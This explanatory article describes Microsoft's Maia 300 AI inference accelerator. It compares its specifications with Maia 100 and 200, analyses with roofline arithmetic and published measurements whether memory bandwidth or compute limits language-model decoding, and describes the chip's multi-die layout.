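# Microsoft's Maia 300: a multi-chiplet AI chip that favours memory bandwidth over raw compute

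## What Maia 300 is and how to read its specifications

Maia 300 is a processor that Microsoft designed to run large language models in its own data centres. The company unveiled it on 12 October 2026 in San Jose at the global summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group whose members share designs for data-centre hardware (Kanchwala, *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip*). *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*, by two Microsoft executives (Borkar and Dighe, 2026), presented the design on the company's Azure blog the same day. *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, from a market research firm (Peddie, 2026), gives the main specifications as 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory beside the processor, a transfer rate of 18 terabytes per second (TB/s) between the two, and compute dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes on its N2P process. A die is one piece of silicon,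 and Maia 300 combines several in one package. Production deployments begin in 2027.

Chips like Maia 300 are called accelerators because they do the arithmetic of AI models much faster than a general-purpose processor can. Here, "accelerator" means one complete Maia package with its memory. Maia 300 is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, rather than training, which produces the model. It is the third Maia generation but only the second designed specifically for inference. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) called the previous chip Microsoft's first silicon optimized specifically for that work. Peddie lists three uses Microsoft has in mind for Maia 300: reasoning over long documents or conversations, chats that need quick replies, and agents that carry out tasks in many steps.

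Maia 200 is already deployed in the United States, Europe and Australia, where its workloads include a limited share of Microsoft Copilot, according to Chiappetta (2026) in *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*. Microsoft plans to add GitHub Copilot and Foundry, its service for businesses that build on AI models, by the end of 2026. From 2027, it wants Maia to become the main hardware for running AI across its products. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) puts the intended scale at several gigawatts of electricity, about the output of several large nuclear reactors.

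Peddie gives 167 kilowatts as the maximum draw of a rack with 96 accelerators, so a gigawatt would power about 575,000 accelerators, before counting the building's cooling and power losses. Press figures for the order differ widely. In August, before the launch, *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Microsoft was seeking TSMC capacity for more than 300,000 chips in 2027, which would draw about half a gigawatt. In October, *Microsoft Maia 300 chip to reduce dependence on Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026) gave a figure of more than 1 million by 2027, or about 1.7 gigawatts. If the lower number is right, "several gigawatts" either is a goal for later years or includes other Maia chips.

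### What happens when a language model answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, many billions of fixed numbers arranged in layers. To produce a token, the processor turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through each layer in turn, multiplying them by that layer's weights. This produces a score for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

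The work falls into two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. Because all the prompt's tokens are known in advance, the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for hundreds or thousands of tokens before it needs the next one, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before, and the chip has to go through the weights again for every new token. Peddie writes that prefill tends to demand heavy computation, while decode often waits on data from memory.

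Besides the weights, the chip rereads data about earlier tokens, which the model uses to choose the next one. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token it has seen: a key, used to judge how relevant that token is to the current one, and a value, which is what the token then contributes. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the chip stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them each time. The cache grows with every token of the conversation.

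A made-up model illustrates the sizes involved. It has 70 billion weights of 4 bits (half a byte) each, which take up 35 GB. Each of its 80 layers stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value of every token, at one byte per number, which comes to about 164 kilobytes per token across all layers. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, such as a long report with questions about it, therefore needs a cache of about 16 GB. The caches for three such conversations take up more memory than the model's weights.

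Operators run many conversations on a chip at once. The chip processes them in a batch, a set of requests that go through the layers together and share each reading of the weights. In the example, the chip must read about 51 GB (35 GB of weights and 16 GB of cache) to produce one token for a single conversation. For ten conversations together it reads about 199 GB but produces ten tokens, so it reads only 20 GB per token. The saving comes entirely from the weights, because each conversation has its own cache, and conversations can share cache only if they begin with the same text. Batching therefore helps less when conversations are long, which is the use Microsoft says it built Maia 300 for.

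### The figures on a specification sheet

HBM capacity is how much data fits in high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory dies beside the processor. Maia 300 has eight HBM4 stacks totalling 288 GB, a third more than Maia 200's 216 GB. Capacity limits how large a model one accelerator can hold and how many conversations fit beside it. The made-up model leaves room for 15 long conversations on Maia 300 and 11 on Maia 200, if nothing else uses the memory. Operators split models that are too large for one accelerator across several.

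Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that can move between HBM and the processor each second. It is easy to confuse with capacity, but in Maia 300 it rose much more than capacity did, from 7 TB/s to 18 TB/s, or about 2.5 times. The batch of ten above needs 199 GB for each round of tokens, which takes at least 28 milliseconds at 7 TB/s and at least 11 at 18 TB/s. Each user in the batch could therefore receive at most about 35 tokens per second at the lower bandwidth and about 90 at the higher one, however fast the arithmetic is. Actual rates would be lower, because a specification sheet gives peak bandwidth and real programs get somewhat less.

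SRAM is small, fast memory on the processor die itself. Reusing data held in SRAM saves bandwidth because the data does not have to be fetched from HBM again. Maia 200 has 272 megabytes of SRAM, roughly one eight-hundredth of its HBM capacity, and a single layer of the made-up model would need about 440 megabytes. SRAM can therefore hold only the parts of a model in use at a given moment. Maia 300's compute dies keep data in SRAM where possible and fetch the rest from HBM, according to *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026).

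Raw compute is the peak number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second, assuming every arithmetic unit is busy in every clock cycle. It is usually given in petaflop/s (a million billion operations per second) or teraflop/s (a thousandth of that). Decode takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Vendors advertise peak compute prominently, but it is the easiest figure to misread because it depends on the number format.

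A number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4; Maia 300 also supports MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of values shares a scaling factor. Narrower numbers need simpler circuits, so more of them fit on a die. Microsoft puts Maia 200's FP4 throughput at twice that of FP8 and eight times that of BF16, according to StorageReview's *Maia 200 signals Microsoft's push toward custom silicon for AI inference*. Narrower formats are also less precise. Microsoft cites industry results in which FP4 preserved the accuracy of a model's answers, though how well it does so depends on the model and on how carefully engineers convert it.

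The choice of number format greatly affects comparisons. A table in heise's *Microsoft Azure* lists 800 teraflop/s for Maia 100 in BF16 and 10,145 for Maia 200 in FP4, nearly 13 times as much. In BF16, the only format for which the table has both chips, Maia 200 reaches 1,268 teraflop/s, or 1.6 times Maia 100's figure. The other factor of eight comes from the switch to FP4, which benefits only models that run well in 4 bits. Some chips don't speed up in narrower formats. The same table lists 2,517 teraflop/s for Amazon's Trainium 3 in both FP8 and FP4. For Nvidia's GB200, heise quotes up to 20,000 teraflop/s in FP4, but that product contains two AI chips, and the figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero and helps only where a model has zeros in the right places.

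Power is usually given as thermal design power (TDP), the heat in watts that the cooling has to remove under sustained load. Electricity and cooling limit how many accelerators a data centre can hold, so operators care about work per watt at least as much as work per chip. Two TDP figures are comparable only if they cover the same hardware, which may be the processor alone, the processor with its memory, or a share of the whole rack.

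### Three generations of Maia

The table compares the three chips. Microsoft's *Azure Maia for the era of AI* describes Maia 100 as the company's first in-house AI accelerator. Its 2023 launch date comes from SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s next-gen Maia 200 chip promises massive performance boost for AI workloads* (2026), and the other Maia 100 figures come from heise. The compute and power figures for Maia 200 come from the technical paper *Maia 200* (Hoefler, 2026), and the Maia 300 figures come from Peddie. A dash means there is no firm figure and doesn't imply that Microsoft has withheld one.

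| | Maia 100 | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2023 | 2026 (January) | 2026 (October); deployments from 2027 |
| TSMC process | N5 | N3P | N2P (compute dies) |
| Memory | 64 GB HBM2E | 216 GB HBM3E | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| Peak compute, FP4 | – | 10.1 petaflop/s | – |
| Peak compute, FP8 | – | 5.1 petaflop/s | – |
| Power (TDP) | 500 W (estimated) | 750 W | – |

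The process row lists TSMC's manufacturing generations, roughly the 5, 3 and 2 nanometre classes. A newer process packs more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. The nanometre figures are now labels and do not measure any particular part of the transistor.

Sources disagree on the power of Maia 200. Hoefler and Microsoft's launch post, *Maia 200*, both give 750 W. heise's table lists 880 W, labelled as an estimate, and heise adds that it is unclear whether the power figure includes the memory and the chip's 28 Ethernet ports. 750 W is the better figure to use because two documents about the chip's design agree on it. The launch post gives 750 W for the "SoC" (system on a chip), so the higher figure may include more parts, though this is a guess.

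The power figures for Maia 300 are less clear than those for Maia 200. The headline of Schilling's German report, *Microsoft Maia 300*, gives 1 kW. The rack figure works out at about 1.7 kW per accelerator, but it includes the host processors, network switches and everything else in the rack. The table leaves the Maia 300 cell empty because neither number can be fairly compared with Maia 200's 750 W without knowing what it covers.

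The two empty compute cells are more of a problem, because Microsoft gave compute lower priority than bandwidth. Peddie reports a much smaller rise in compute than in bandwidth, but a percentage is a poor substitute for a peak figure with its number format.

Nearly everything public about Maia 300 comes from Microsoft. The sources are the company's post, its diagrams of the chip, and press reports that mostly repeat the same material, with some arithmetic and doubts of their own. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have questioned the announcement's headline claim about tokens per watt. Deutscher and Peddie present the main performance figures as Microsoft's estimates or expectations. No outside measurement of the chip has come to light so far, which is unsurprising for hardware that enters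 production use in 2027. When Peddie wrote, Microsoft had not said what share of its AI work Maia would carry or named any outside customers. Peddie suggested watching Ignite, Microsoft's November 2026 conference, for more, but the published specifications still date from October.

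## Working out whether memory or compute limits a language model

A chip with 2.5 times the memory bandwidth runs a model faster only if memory bandwidth was limiting the model's speed. A specification sheet, a description of the model and simple arithmetic are enough to estimate whether it was.

### The larger of two times

To produce the next token for every conversation in a batch, the chip has to read a certain number of bytes from HBM and carry out a certain number of operations. Bytes divided by memory bandwidth gives the shortest time the reading can take. Operations divided by peak compute gives the shortest time the arithmetic can take. The chip can fetch the next weights while it multiplies the current ones, so the two times overlap, and the longer one sets the minimum:

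decode step time ≥ the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak compute)

If the reading takes longer, the work is memory-bound and faster arithmetic would not help. If the arithmetic takes longer, the work is compute-bound and extra bandwidth would not help. Real steps take longer than this minimum because no program reaches both peaks, and some software alternates between reading and computing, so the two times partly add up.

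The same comparison can be made with two ratios. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a workload performs per byte it reads. Machine balance is the chip's peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. This gives the number of operations the chip could do in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Work is memory-bound when its intensity is below the machine balance and compute-bound when above. Maia 200 has a balance of about 1,449 operations per byte in FP4 (10,145 teraflop/s divided by 7 TB/s), 725 in FP8 and 181 in BF16. Hoefler gives 674 for FP8 and 169 for BF16, measured on a test system with a slightly lower peak.

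Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published this method in 2009 as the roofline model, named after the shape of its graph. The graph plots the highest speed a chip can reach against arithmetic intensity. The line rises while the limit is intensity times bandwidth, then runs flat once it reaches the chip's peak compute at the machine balance. On Maia 200, work that does four operations per byte can run at no more than 28 teraflop/s, or 0.3% of the FP4 peak. More bandwidth makes the slope steeper but doesn't raise the flat part.

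### One conversation with Qwen 2.5 7B

Hoefler's paper on Maia 200 ends with a worked example in which Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 7B, running in BF16, produces one token of a single conversation that already has 16,384 tokens. The weights take up 14.14 GB. The KV cache adds about 0.94 GB, because each of the model's 28 layers stores a key and a value for every token, and each key or value consists of 4 sets of 128 numbers at two bytes per number. The chip therefore has to read about 15.1 GB to produce one token.

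At 7 TB/s that takes 2.15 milliseconds, so Maia 200 can produce at most about 464 tokens per second for this conversation. The arithmetic, about 14 billion operations for the weights and 7 billion for the cache, would take 16 microseconds at the chip's BF16 peak. Reading therefore takes some 130 times as long as computing. At Maia 300's 18 TB/s the ceiling rises to about 1,190 tokens per second, so this workload could in principle speed up by the full factor of 2.5 even if the new chip had no more compute.

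Hoefler reports 2,434 tokens per second for the example, five times the first ceiling. One Maia 200 running one BF16 conversation could not reach that speed by reading everything from HBM, since it would need about 37 TB/s, and its SRAM is far too small to hold the weights. Several chips, or several conversations in a batch, could produce such a figure, but the paper describes neither for this test. Until Microsoft explains the set-up, the figure is not a reliable measure of the chip's speed.

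Measured speeds on other chips fall well below their ceilings. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran the same model in the same format, one conversation at a time, on four Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) and compared each result with the minimum reading time. At 2,048 tokens of context, the L4, a small card with 0.3 TB/s of bandwidth, reached 81% of its ceiling, while the H100, a data-centre GPU with 3.35 TB/s, reached 27%. At 16,384 tokens, the length in Hoefler's example, the H100 reached 23.5%, or about 49 tokens per second compared with the 207 or so its bandwidth would allow.

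Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to launch overhead. A decode step consists of many small programs, and the host processor spends a little time starting each one. That time is barely noticeable on a slow card but takes up a large part of the step on a fast one. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of programs once and replayed it, which removes most of the starting time. The H100 became 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times. The overhead evidently does slow the H100, but removing it would lift the card from 27% of its ceiling to only about 34%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

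The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth, yet by Chen's fractions it produced tokens only about 3.7 times as fast. A workload can therefore do far too little arithmetic to be compute-bound and still get much less than the full benefit of faster memory. Microsoft's software has to keep such overheads small if a single conversation on Maia 300 is to run anything like 2.5 times as fast.

### How large a batch has to be

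One conversation leaves nearly all the arithmetic units idle. Batching puts them to work, and it is easiest to see how far in a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with the KV cache left out at first. The batch shares each reading of the weights, and every half-byte FP4 weight brings two operations per conversation, so the arithmetic intensity is four operations per byte times the batch size. Compute becomes the limit when that product reaches the machine balance:

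crossover batch (FP4 weights) = machine balance ÷ 4

On Maia 200 this comes to about 362 conversations. Below that number, the chip spends longer reading weights than multiplying them, so another conversation adds almost no time, but above it each additional conversation lengthens the step. The same calculation gives the crossover for other formats.

| Format of weights and arithmetic on Maia 200 | Machine balance (operations per byte) | Intensity per conversation in the batch | Crossover batch |
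|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 181 | 1 | 181 |
| FP8 | 725 | 2 | 362 |
| FP4 | 1,449 | 4 | 362 |

FP8 and FP4 have the same crossover because going from 8 bits to 4 doubles both the chip's peak and the operations done per byte. The table assumes that the chip multiplies numbers in the format it stores them in. Engineers sometimes store weights in 4 bits but convert them to BF16 just before multiplying, to keep more accuracy. The chip then still does four operations per byte for each conversation, but it is limited to its lower BF16 peak, so the crossover falls to about 45. At a batch of 100, the same dense model on a Maia 200 would be memory-bound with FP4 arithmetic and compute-bound with BF16.

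Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, looked for the crossover on a version of the H100 with a BF16 balance of 214. They ran four models of 8 to 32 billion weights and read the chip's hardware counters. During the large matrix multiplications in decode, with batches of one to eight, the arithmetic units averaged 7.9% of their capacity, while the memory ran at about 64%. In prefill the arithmetic units reached 92%. The researchers estimated from these trends that arithmetic and memory would be equally busy at batches of 25 to 49 for most of the multiplications, far below the 214 that the roofline gives for BF16.

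Much of that difference comes from padding. The H100 multiplies BF16 matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and in decode each conversation supplies one row. The chip fills the remaining rows with zeros and multiplies those too. In a batch of 32, half the rows are zeros, but they still count towards measured utilisation. Utilisation can therefore be high while the chip does little useful arithmetic, so the percentage is a poor way to tell which resource limits a model. Maia 200's matrix units work on blocks 32 wide, according to Hoefler, so small batches probably leave some of their capacity unused in the same way.

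### What long conversations do to the crossover

The figure of 362 leaves out the KV cache. Attention, the part of each layer that uses the cache, compares the current token with every stored key and combines the stored values based on the results. Most recent models use each stored key in several comparisons, which saves memory. Each stored number is used in two operations per comparison. If eight comparisons share each key and the numbers are one byte long, attention does 16 operations per byte. That is far below Maia 200's FP8 balance of 725, and a larger batch does not raise it because the chip must read a separate cache for each conversation.

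The made-up model with 70 billion FP4 weights shows how quickly this matters. Each conversation that joins the batch adds 140 billion operations on the weights, which take about 14 microseconds at Maia 200's FP4 peak. It also adds a cache, which takes about 23 microseconds to read for every thousand tokens of context. The batch has to be large enough for the surplus of arithmetic over cache reading to make up for the time spent reading the weights:

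crossover batch = time to read the weights ÷ (arithmetic time per conversation − cache reading time per conversation)

Reading the weights takes 5 milliseconds. With no cache to read, the formula gives 362 again. With 300 tokens of context per conversation, it gives about 740. At roughly 600 tokens the two times in the brackets are equal. Beyond that, each new conversation adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so no batch size makes the model compute-bound. Six hundred tokens is about a page of text, much less than the long documents and agent sessions that Microsoft built Maia 300 for.

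This threshold depends on both the chip and the model. A lower machine balance makes arithmetic slower relative to reading, so longer conversations can still reach the compute limit. They can also reach it when the model stores fewer or narrower numbers per token. A result for one GPU in BF16 therefore may not hold for a chip that computes in FP4.

In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) ran four small models, of 1.3 to 13 billion weights, on an H100 with 64 GB of memory and increased the batch size until the memory was full. Each request had a 161-token prompt and a 338-token answer. The throughput of OPT-2.7B, an open model from Meta, rose only 33.8-fold, from 225 tokens per second for a single request to 7,607 for a batch of 256. Other researchers had generally attributed this levelling-off to large batches becoming compute-bound.

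The hardware counters showed instead that, during attention at the largest batches, the chip read from memory at 93 to 96% of peak bandwidth and spent more than half its cycles waiting for data. Attention did between 0.5 and 1 operation per byte at both the smallest and largest batch sizes. That fits the arithmetic above, because these older models make only one comparison per stored key and use two bytes per number. In the smallest model, attention grew from about 5% of the step at small batches to over 40% at large ones because the caches became much larger than the weights. The keys and values for 512 finished requests take up about 50 GB, while the weights take up less than 3 GB.

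Two things limit how widely this result applies. Newer models share keys and so store much less per token, and small models have unusually small weights compared with their caches. Average read traffic over the whole of decode was also only 48 to 77% of the peak, partly because the GPU sat idle while the host processor prepared the next step. Recasens and colleagues used some of this idle time by running two or more copies of a model on the same chip, which raised the smallest model's throughput by about a third.

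Siavashi and colleagues saw a different pattern with newer models and a newer attention program, FlashAttention-3. Attention spent most of its waiting time on synchronisation inside the chip rather than on memory, and they conclude that faster HBM would speed up the weight multiplications but not attention. One of their tests is hard to interpret. They list 32 requests of 16,384 tokens for Qwen3-14B. Separate caches for these requests would need 86 GB and the weights nearly 30 GB more, but the card has only 94 GB. Either the requests shared cached text, which would reduce the memory traffic, or fewer than 32 ran at once. The direct evidence on whether attention in current models saturates the memory is mixed, and the answer depends on the software as much as on the chip.

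Long contexts also limit how large a batch can get. In another test by Siavashi and colleagues, Qwen3-32B ran with 32 requests of 2,048 tokens each, and the arithmetic units were 72.6% busy during the weight multiplications. When the requests were 16,384 tokens long, only four fitted in memory, and the figure fell to 23.8%.

### How quickly users expect an answer

Even a batch that fits in memory can generate tokens too slowly for users. Hoefler gives 20 to 30 milliseconds per token as a typical limit for services where users watch the answer appear. Maia 200 takes 31 milliseconds to read its full 216 GB once, so it would exceed that limit if it read all its memory in every step.

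In the example with 100,000-token conversations, a 20-millisecond limit lets Maia 200 read 140 GB per step, which is enough for the weights and six conversations, although 11 would fit in memory. At peak bandwidth, Maia 300 needs only 16 milliseconds to read its full 288 GB, so it could serve all 15 conversations that fit. The extra bandwidth therefore lets the operator serve 2.5 times as many users per chip, rather than give each one faster answers. Both chips would serve fewer users if they reached only part of their peak bandwidth.

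Researchers disagree about how large batches are in practice. Siavashi and colleagues write that production systems rarely run decode with 25 or more requests, because users would wait too long, though they give no data. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *NanoFlow*, consider hundreds of requests per batch easy to reach in a large service. The two groups may have different services in mind. Eight GPUs that split a model have eight times the bandwidth and memory of one, so they can hold many more conversations and still answer quickly. The ratio of compute to bandwidth stays the same.

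### Models that use only some of their weights

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. In most of their layers, a small program called a router sends each token to only a few of many blocks of weights, the experts. This saves arithmetic because each token uses only a fraction of the model. It saves much less reading from memory, because the tokens in a batch choose different experts and the chip has to fetch every expert that any of them uses.

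Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, give a formula for how many experts that is. If a layer has N experts, each token uses k of them, and the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of B tokens touches on average

N × (1 − (1 − k/N)^B) experts.

The Qwen3 models have 128 experts per layer and use 8 per token. A batch of 16 tokens uses about 82 different experts, so the chip reads about ten times as much expert data to produce 16 times as many tokens, and each expert serves only about one and a half tokens. In FP4, that is about 6 operations per byte, compared with 64 for a dense model at the same batch size. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses the same formula to estimate memory traffic.

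Actual routers do not spread tokens evenly, but the number of experts used grows with batch size in a similar way. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 tokens used 62% of all experts and batches of 64 used 95%. Once a batch uses nearly all of them, the amount of weight data read stops growing, and the experts behave like a dense layer with a much smaller batch. Each expert in Qwen3 receives on average only one token in 16, so the crossover batch is 16 times that of a dense model. Oncescu and colleagues put it at about 1,600 requests for the GPUs they consider. With FP4 weights and arithmetic on Maia 200, it would be about 5,800 before counting the KV cache.

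The prediction that follows is easy to test. If reading the experts sets the pace, the time for a layer should depend on how many experts the batch touches and hardly at all on how many tokens each one receives. Oncescu and colleagues write the time as

b × (experts touched) + a × (batch size × experts per token),

where b is the time to fetch one expert and a is the time to compute one token's share of the work in it. On an H100 running Qwen3-30B they found that the time did rise roughly in a straight line with the number of experts touched. *BASE* (2026) reports a similar line for three models at a batch of 16 on a different Nvidia GPU.

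Oncescu and colleagues then changed the routing so that each token kept its most important experts and took others only from those the chip was already fetching for the rest of the batch. With 16 requests, this cut the time spent in expert layers by 39% in Qwen3-30B and 15% in the larger Qwen3-235B, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Each token still used about the same number of experts where enough suitable ones were available, so the saving came mainly from reading less data from memory. This is good evidence that memory was the limit.

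Operators can enlarge the batch that each expert sees by spreading the experts over many accelerators and sending each token to the accelerators that hold its experts. This adds a third time to the comparison, the time data spend on the network between chips. Ma and Patterson, two Google researchers, argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that in decode the delay of each message often matters more than the network's bandwidth, because the messages are small and frequent. A chip can then be left waiting for data from other chips, and neither more HBM bandwidth nor more compute shortens that wait.

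Ma and Patterson also sort the main trends in language models by the hardware they strain. Mixtures of experts, long contexts, and models that reason at length before answering, handle images and sound, or look up documents all need more memory capacity and bandwidth. In their table, only diffusion, which produces many tokens together and then refines them over several rounds, strains compute. This is an analysis of trends, not a measurement, but it agrees with most of the measurements above.

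Their case that hardware has moved in the wrong direction is weaker for language models. They note that the compute of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth grew only 17-fold. But the compute figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation, whereas language models use 16 bits or fewer. In 16-bit arithmetic, the machine balance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose much more slowly, from 139 in 2017 to 281 in 2024, according to a table in Zhu and colleagues. Switching between BF16 and FP4 on Maia 200 changes the balance by a factor of eight, while the balance of Nvidia's GPUs roughly doubled over those seven years.

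### When decode runs out of compute

Zhu and colleagues are the main researchers who dispute that memory limits language models. They studied LLaMA-2 70B, a dense model from Meta, on eight A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, with a batch of 2,048 tokens that mixed prompts in prefill with conversations in decode. They calculated from the specifications that one pass through the model would need 114 milliseconds of compute, 45 of memory access and 31 of network traffic. They then timed each operation, and most of the timings agreed with the longest of the three estimates for that operation.

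Prefill accounts for part of that compute. But by the paper's numbers, about half the batch can be conversations in decode. Those alone would need nearly 60 milliseconds of compute and at most 45 milliseconds of memory access, so decode by itself would also have been compute-bound, though not by much. Attention in decode remained memory-bound throughout, with 29 milliseconds of memory reads and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic.

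The crossover formula reconciles this with the opposite result of Recasens and colleagues. The A100s have a machine balance of only 156 in 16-bit arithmetic, and LLaMA-2 70B has many weights and shares its keys, so conversations can reach about 2,700 tokens before reading their caches takes longer than doing their arithmetic. If the batch contained about 1,000 conversations, the memory traffic in the test implies that they averaged about 1,400 tokens. Maia 200's balance in FP4 is nine times that of the A100, so the same batch would probably be memory-bound on Maia 200 if the model ran entirely in FP4.

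Taking a single maximum for the whole step underestimates its time when the parts run one after another. The serving programs that Zhu and colleagues examined ran the compute-bound multiplications, the memory-bound attention and the network transfers in sequence, so each resource sat idle while another was in use. The step took roughly the sum of the longest times for each part, and compute utilisation was about 40%. More bandwidth then shortens attention and more compute shortens the multiplications, so either one speeds up the step. Their own program split each batch into smaller pieces so that different kinds of work could overlap, and its throughput was on average 1.91 times that of the existing programs.

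Speculative decoding is another way to move decode towards the compute limit. A small, fast model or an added predictor guesses the next few tokens. The large model can then check all the guesses in a single pass because, as in a prompt, the tokens are already available. It keeps the guesses that match its own choices, up to the first mistake. If it checks three guesses and computes one further token, each conversation needs as much arithmetic on the weights as four would in ordinary decoding, but the chip still reads the weights only once. On Maia 200, the crossover for a dense FP4 model with short contexts would fall from 362 conversations to about 90.

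Speculation uses idle compute, so its speed-up indirectly measures how much compute is idle. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, measured this speed-up on an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school mathematics problems. With one method, EAGLE, the model produced tokens 1.73 times as fast as without speculation at a batch of one, but only 1.21 times as fast at a batch of 128. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing overhead of checking guesses that turn out wrong. This checking adds almost no time at small batches but competes with useful work at large ones.

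The batch size at which speculative decoding stops helping varies widely. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a speed-up of more than 2.5 times at a batch size of one for agents writing code with Qwen3-8B, but above a batch size of 32, speculation was slower than ordinary decoding. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), the benefit shrank as batch size increased for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion weights, but grew for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One reason the paper gives for such exceptions is that long contexts keep attention memory-bound even when the batch is large, which keeps the whole step memory-bound too.

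In a mixture of experts, speculation can add memory reads that dense models avoid, because the guessed tokens may need experts that the chip would not otherwise have fetched. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) compares the resulting slowdown with what counting bytes would predict for a single conversation. It divides the time of an ordinary step by the time of a checking step, so a value of 1 means that checking adds no time. Counting the bytes of the experts actually used gave values that were too low by 0.06 for Mixtral, which has a few large experts, and by 0.37 for Qwen3-235B, which has many small ones. Fetching several times as many small experts took much less extra time than expected from their size. For models with many small experts, dividing bytes by bandwidth can still give the minimum time for a step, but it poorly predicts how much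 longer the step takes when the chip has more to read.

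## How the chip is divided into separate dies

Maia 300 spreads its processing circuits over at least seven dies, with eight stacks of memory beside them, whereas Maia 200 has all its processing circuits on one die. The split gave Microsoft's engineers more room for memory, but data now have to cross between dies inside the package, which takes energy and time.

### The parts of the package

Four of the dies are compute chiplets, which do the arithmetic and contain fast SRAM. According to Deutscher, the eight 36 GB HBM4 stacks sit on either side of them. A device-control chiplet manages the power supply to the main components and collects telemetry, the running measurements operators use to monitor a chip. Two more chiplets move data into and out of the accelerator.

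ServerNews' *Microsoft представила ИИ-ускорители Azure Maia 300* (2026), a Russian news report, lists the external connections as 32 Ethernet ports of 400 gigabits per second each and a 16-lane PCIe 6.0 connection. The Ethernet ports link the accelerator to others and together carry 1.6 TB/s in each direction, less than a tenth of the HBM bandwidth. The PCIe connection is the kind usually used to reach a host processor.

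The compute chiplets use N2P, while others use a cheaper 3-nanometre process for jobs such as moving data off the processor, according to *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Express Tribune. Reuters does not specify whether the device-control chiplet uses the 3-nanometre process.

Microsoft has published a diagram of the chip, but the press descriptions do not make clear where the memory controllers are. These circuits turn requests for data into signals for an HBM stack. Peddie writes that memory-controller and input/output functions sit on separate dies from the compute, and ServerNews also describes computing, memory control and input/output as separate. Yet Deutscher's list includes no memory chiplet. The two chiplets that move data in and out may contain the controllers, or the package may have further dies that the list omits.

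The location of the memory controllers matters because HBM traffic is much larger than network traffic. If the two chiplets handle only outside connections, their links to the compute chiplets need to carry little more than the Ethernet ports' 1.6 TB/s each way. If they also contain the memory controllers, the links must carry all the HBM traffic too, which adds another 18 TB/s.

AMD put the memory controllers on input/output dies in its MI350 accelerators. Wccftech, a hardware news site, describes two such dies, each with four HBM3E controllers, serving a total of eight compute dies. AMD stacks the compute dies on top of the input/output dies, which keeps the connections between them short and allows very many of them. Seen from above, an MI350 also looks like a group of compute dies with memory on either side, so Deutscher's description of Maia 300 fits either a stacked or a flat arrangement.

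### Maia 200's single die

On Maia 200, the memory controllers, network ports and arithmetic units are all on one die. Hoefler describes the die as close to the largest that a lithography machine can print and gives its dimensions as 26 by 33 mm. Their product is 858 mm², exactly the limit stated in NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*, so the dimensions may be those of the limit rather than of the die. NAND Research estimates the die's area at 836 mm². ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from Microsoft's talk at a chip-design conference, gives 820 mm². The talk is the better source because it came from the chip's designers.

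The arithmetic units sit in four clusters, each with its own block of SRAM and nine or ten tiles. Each tile combines a matrix-multiplication unit, a vector processor for other operations and a small memory. An on-chip network with separate wiring for data and control messages links the clusters to HBM, the host connection and 28 built-in Ethernet ports. A device-control block coordinates the chip.

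The die and its six HBM3E stacks sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Each stack has 1,024 data connections, and the wiring in an ordinary chip package is too coarse to fit that many in so small a space. TSMC calls this packaging method CoWoS-S. The finished package measures 75 by 75 mm.

Most of the blocks on Maia 200 have a counterpart among the chiplets of Maia 300.

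| Function | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and fast SRAM | Four clusters on the single die | Four compute chiplets |
| Power management and monitoring | Blocks on the single die | Device-control chiplet |
| Network and host connections | 28 Ethernet ports and PCIe on the single die | 32 Ethernet ports and PCIe 6.0, probably on the two data-movement chiplets |
| Memory controllers | On the single die | Separate from the compute chiplets, exact location unclear |
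| Memory | Six HBM3E stacks | Eight HBM4 stacks |

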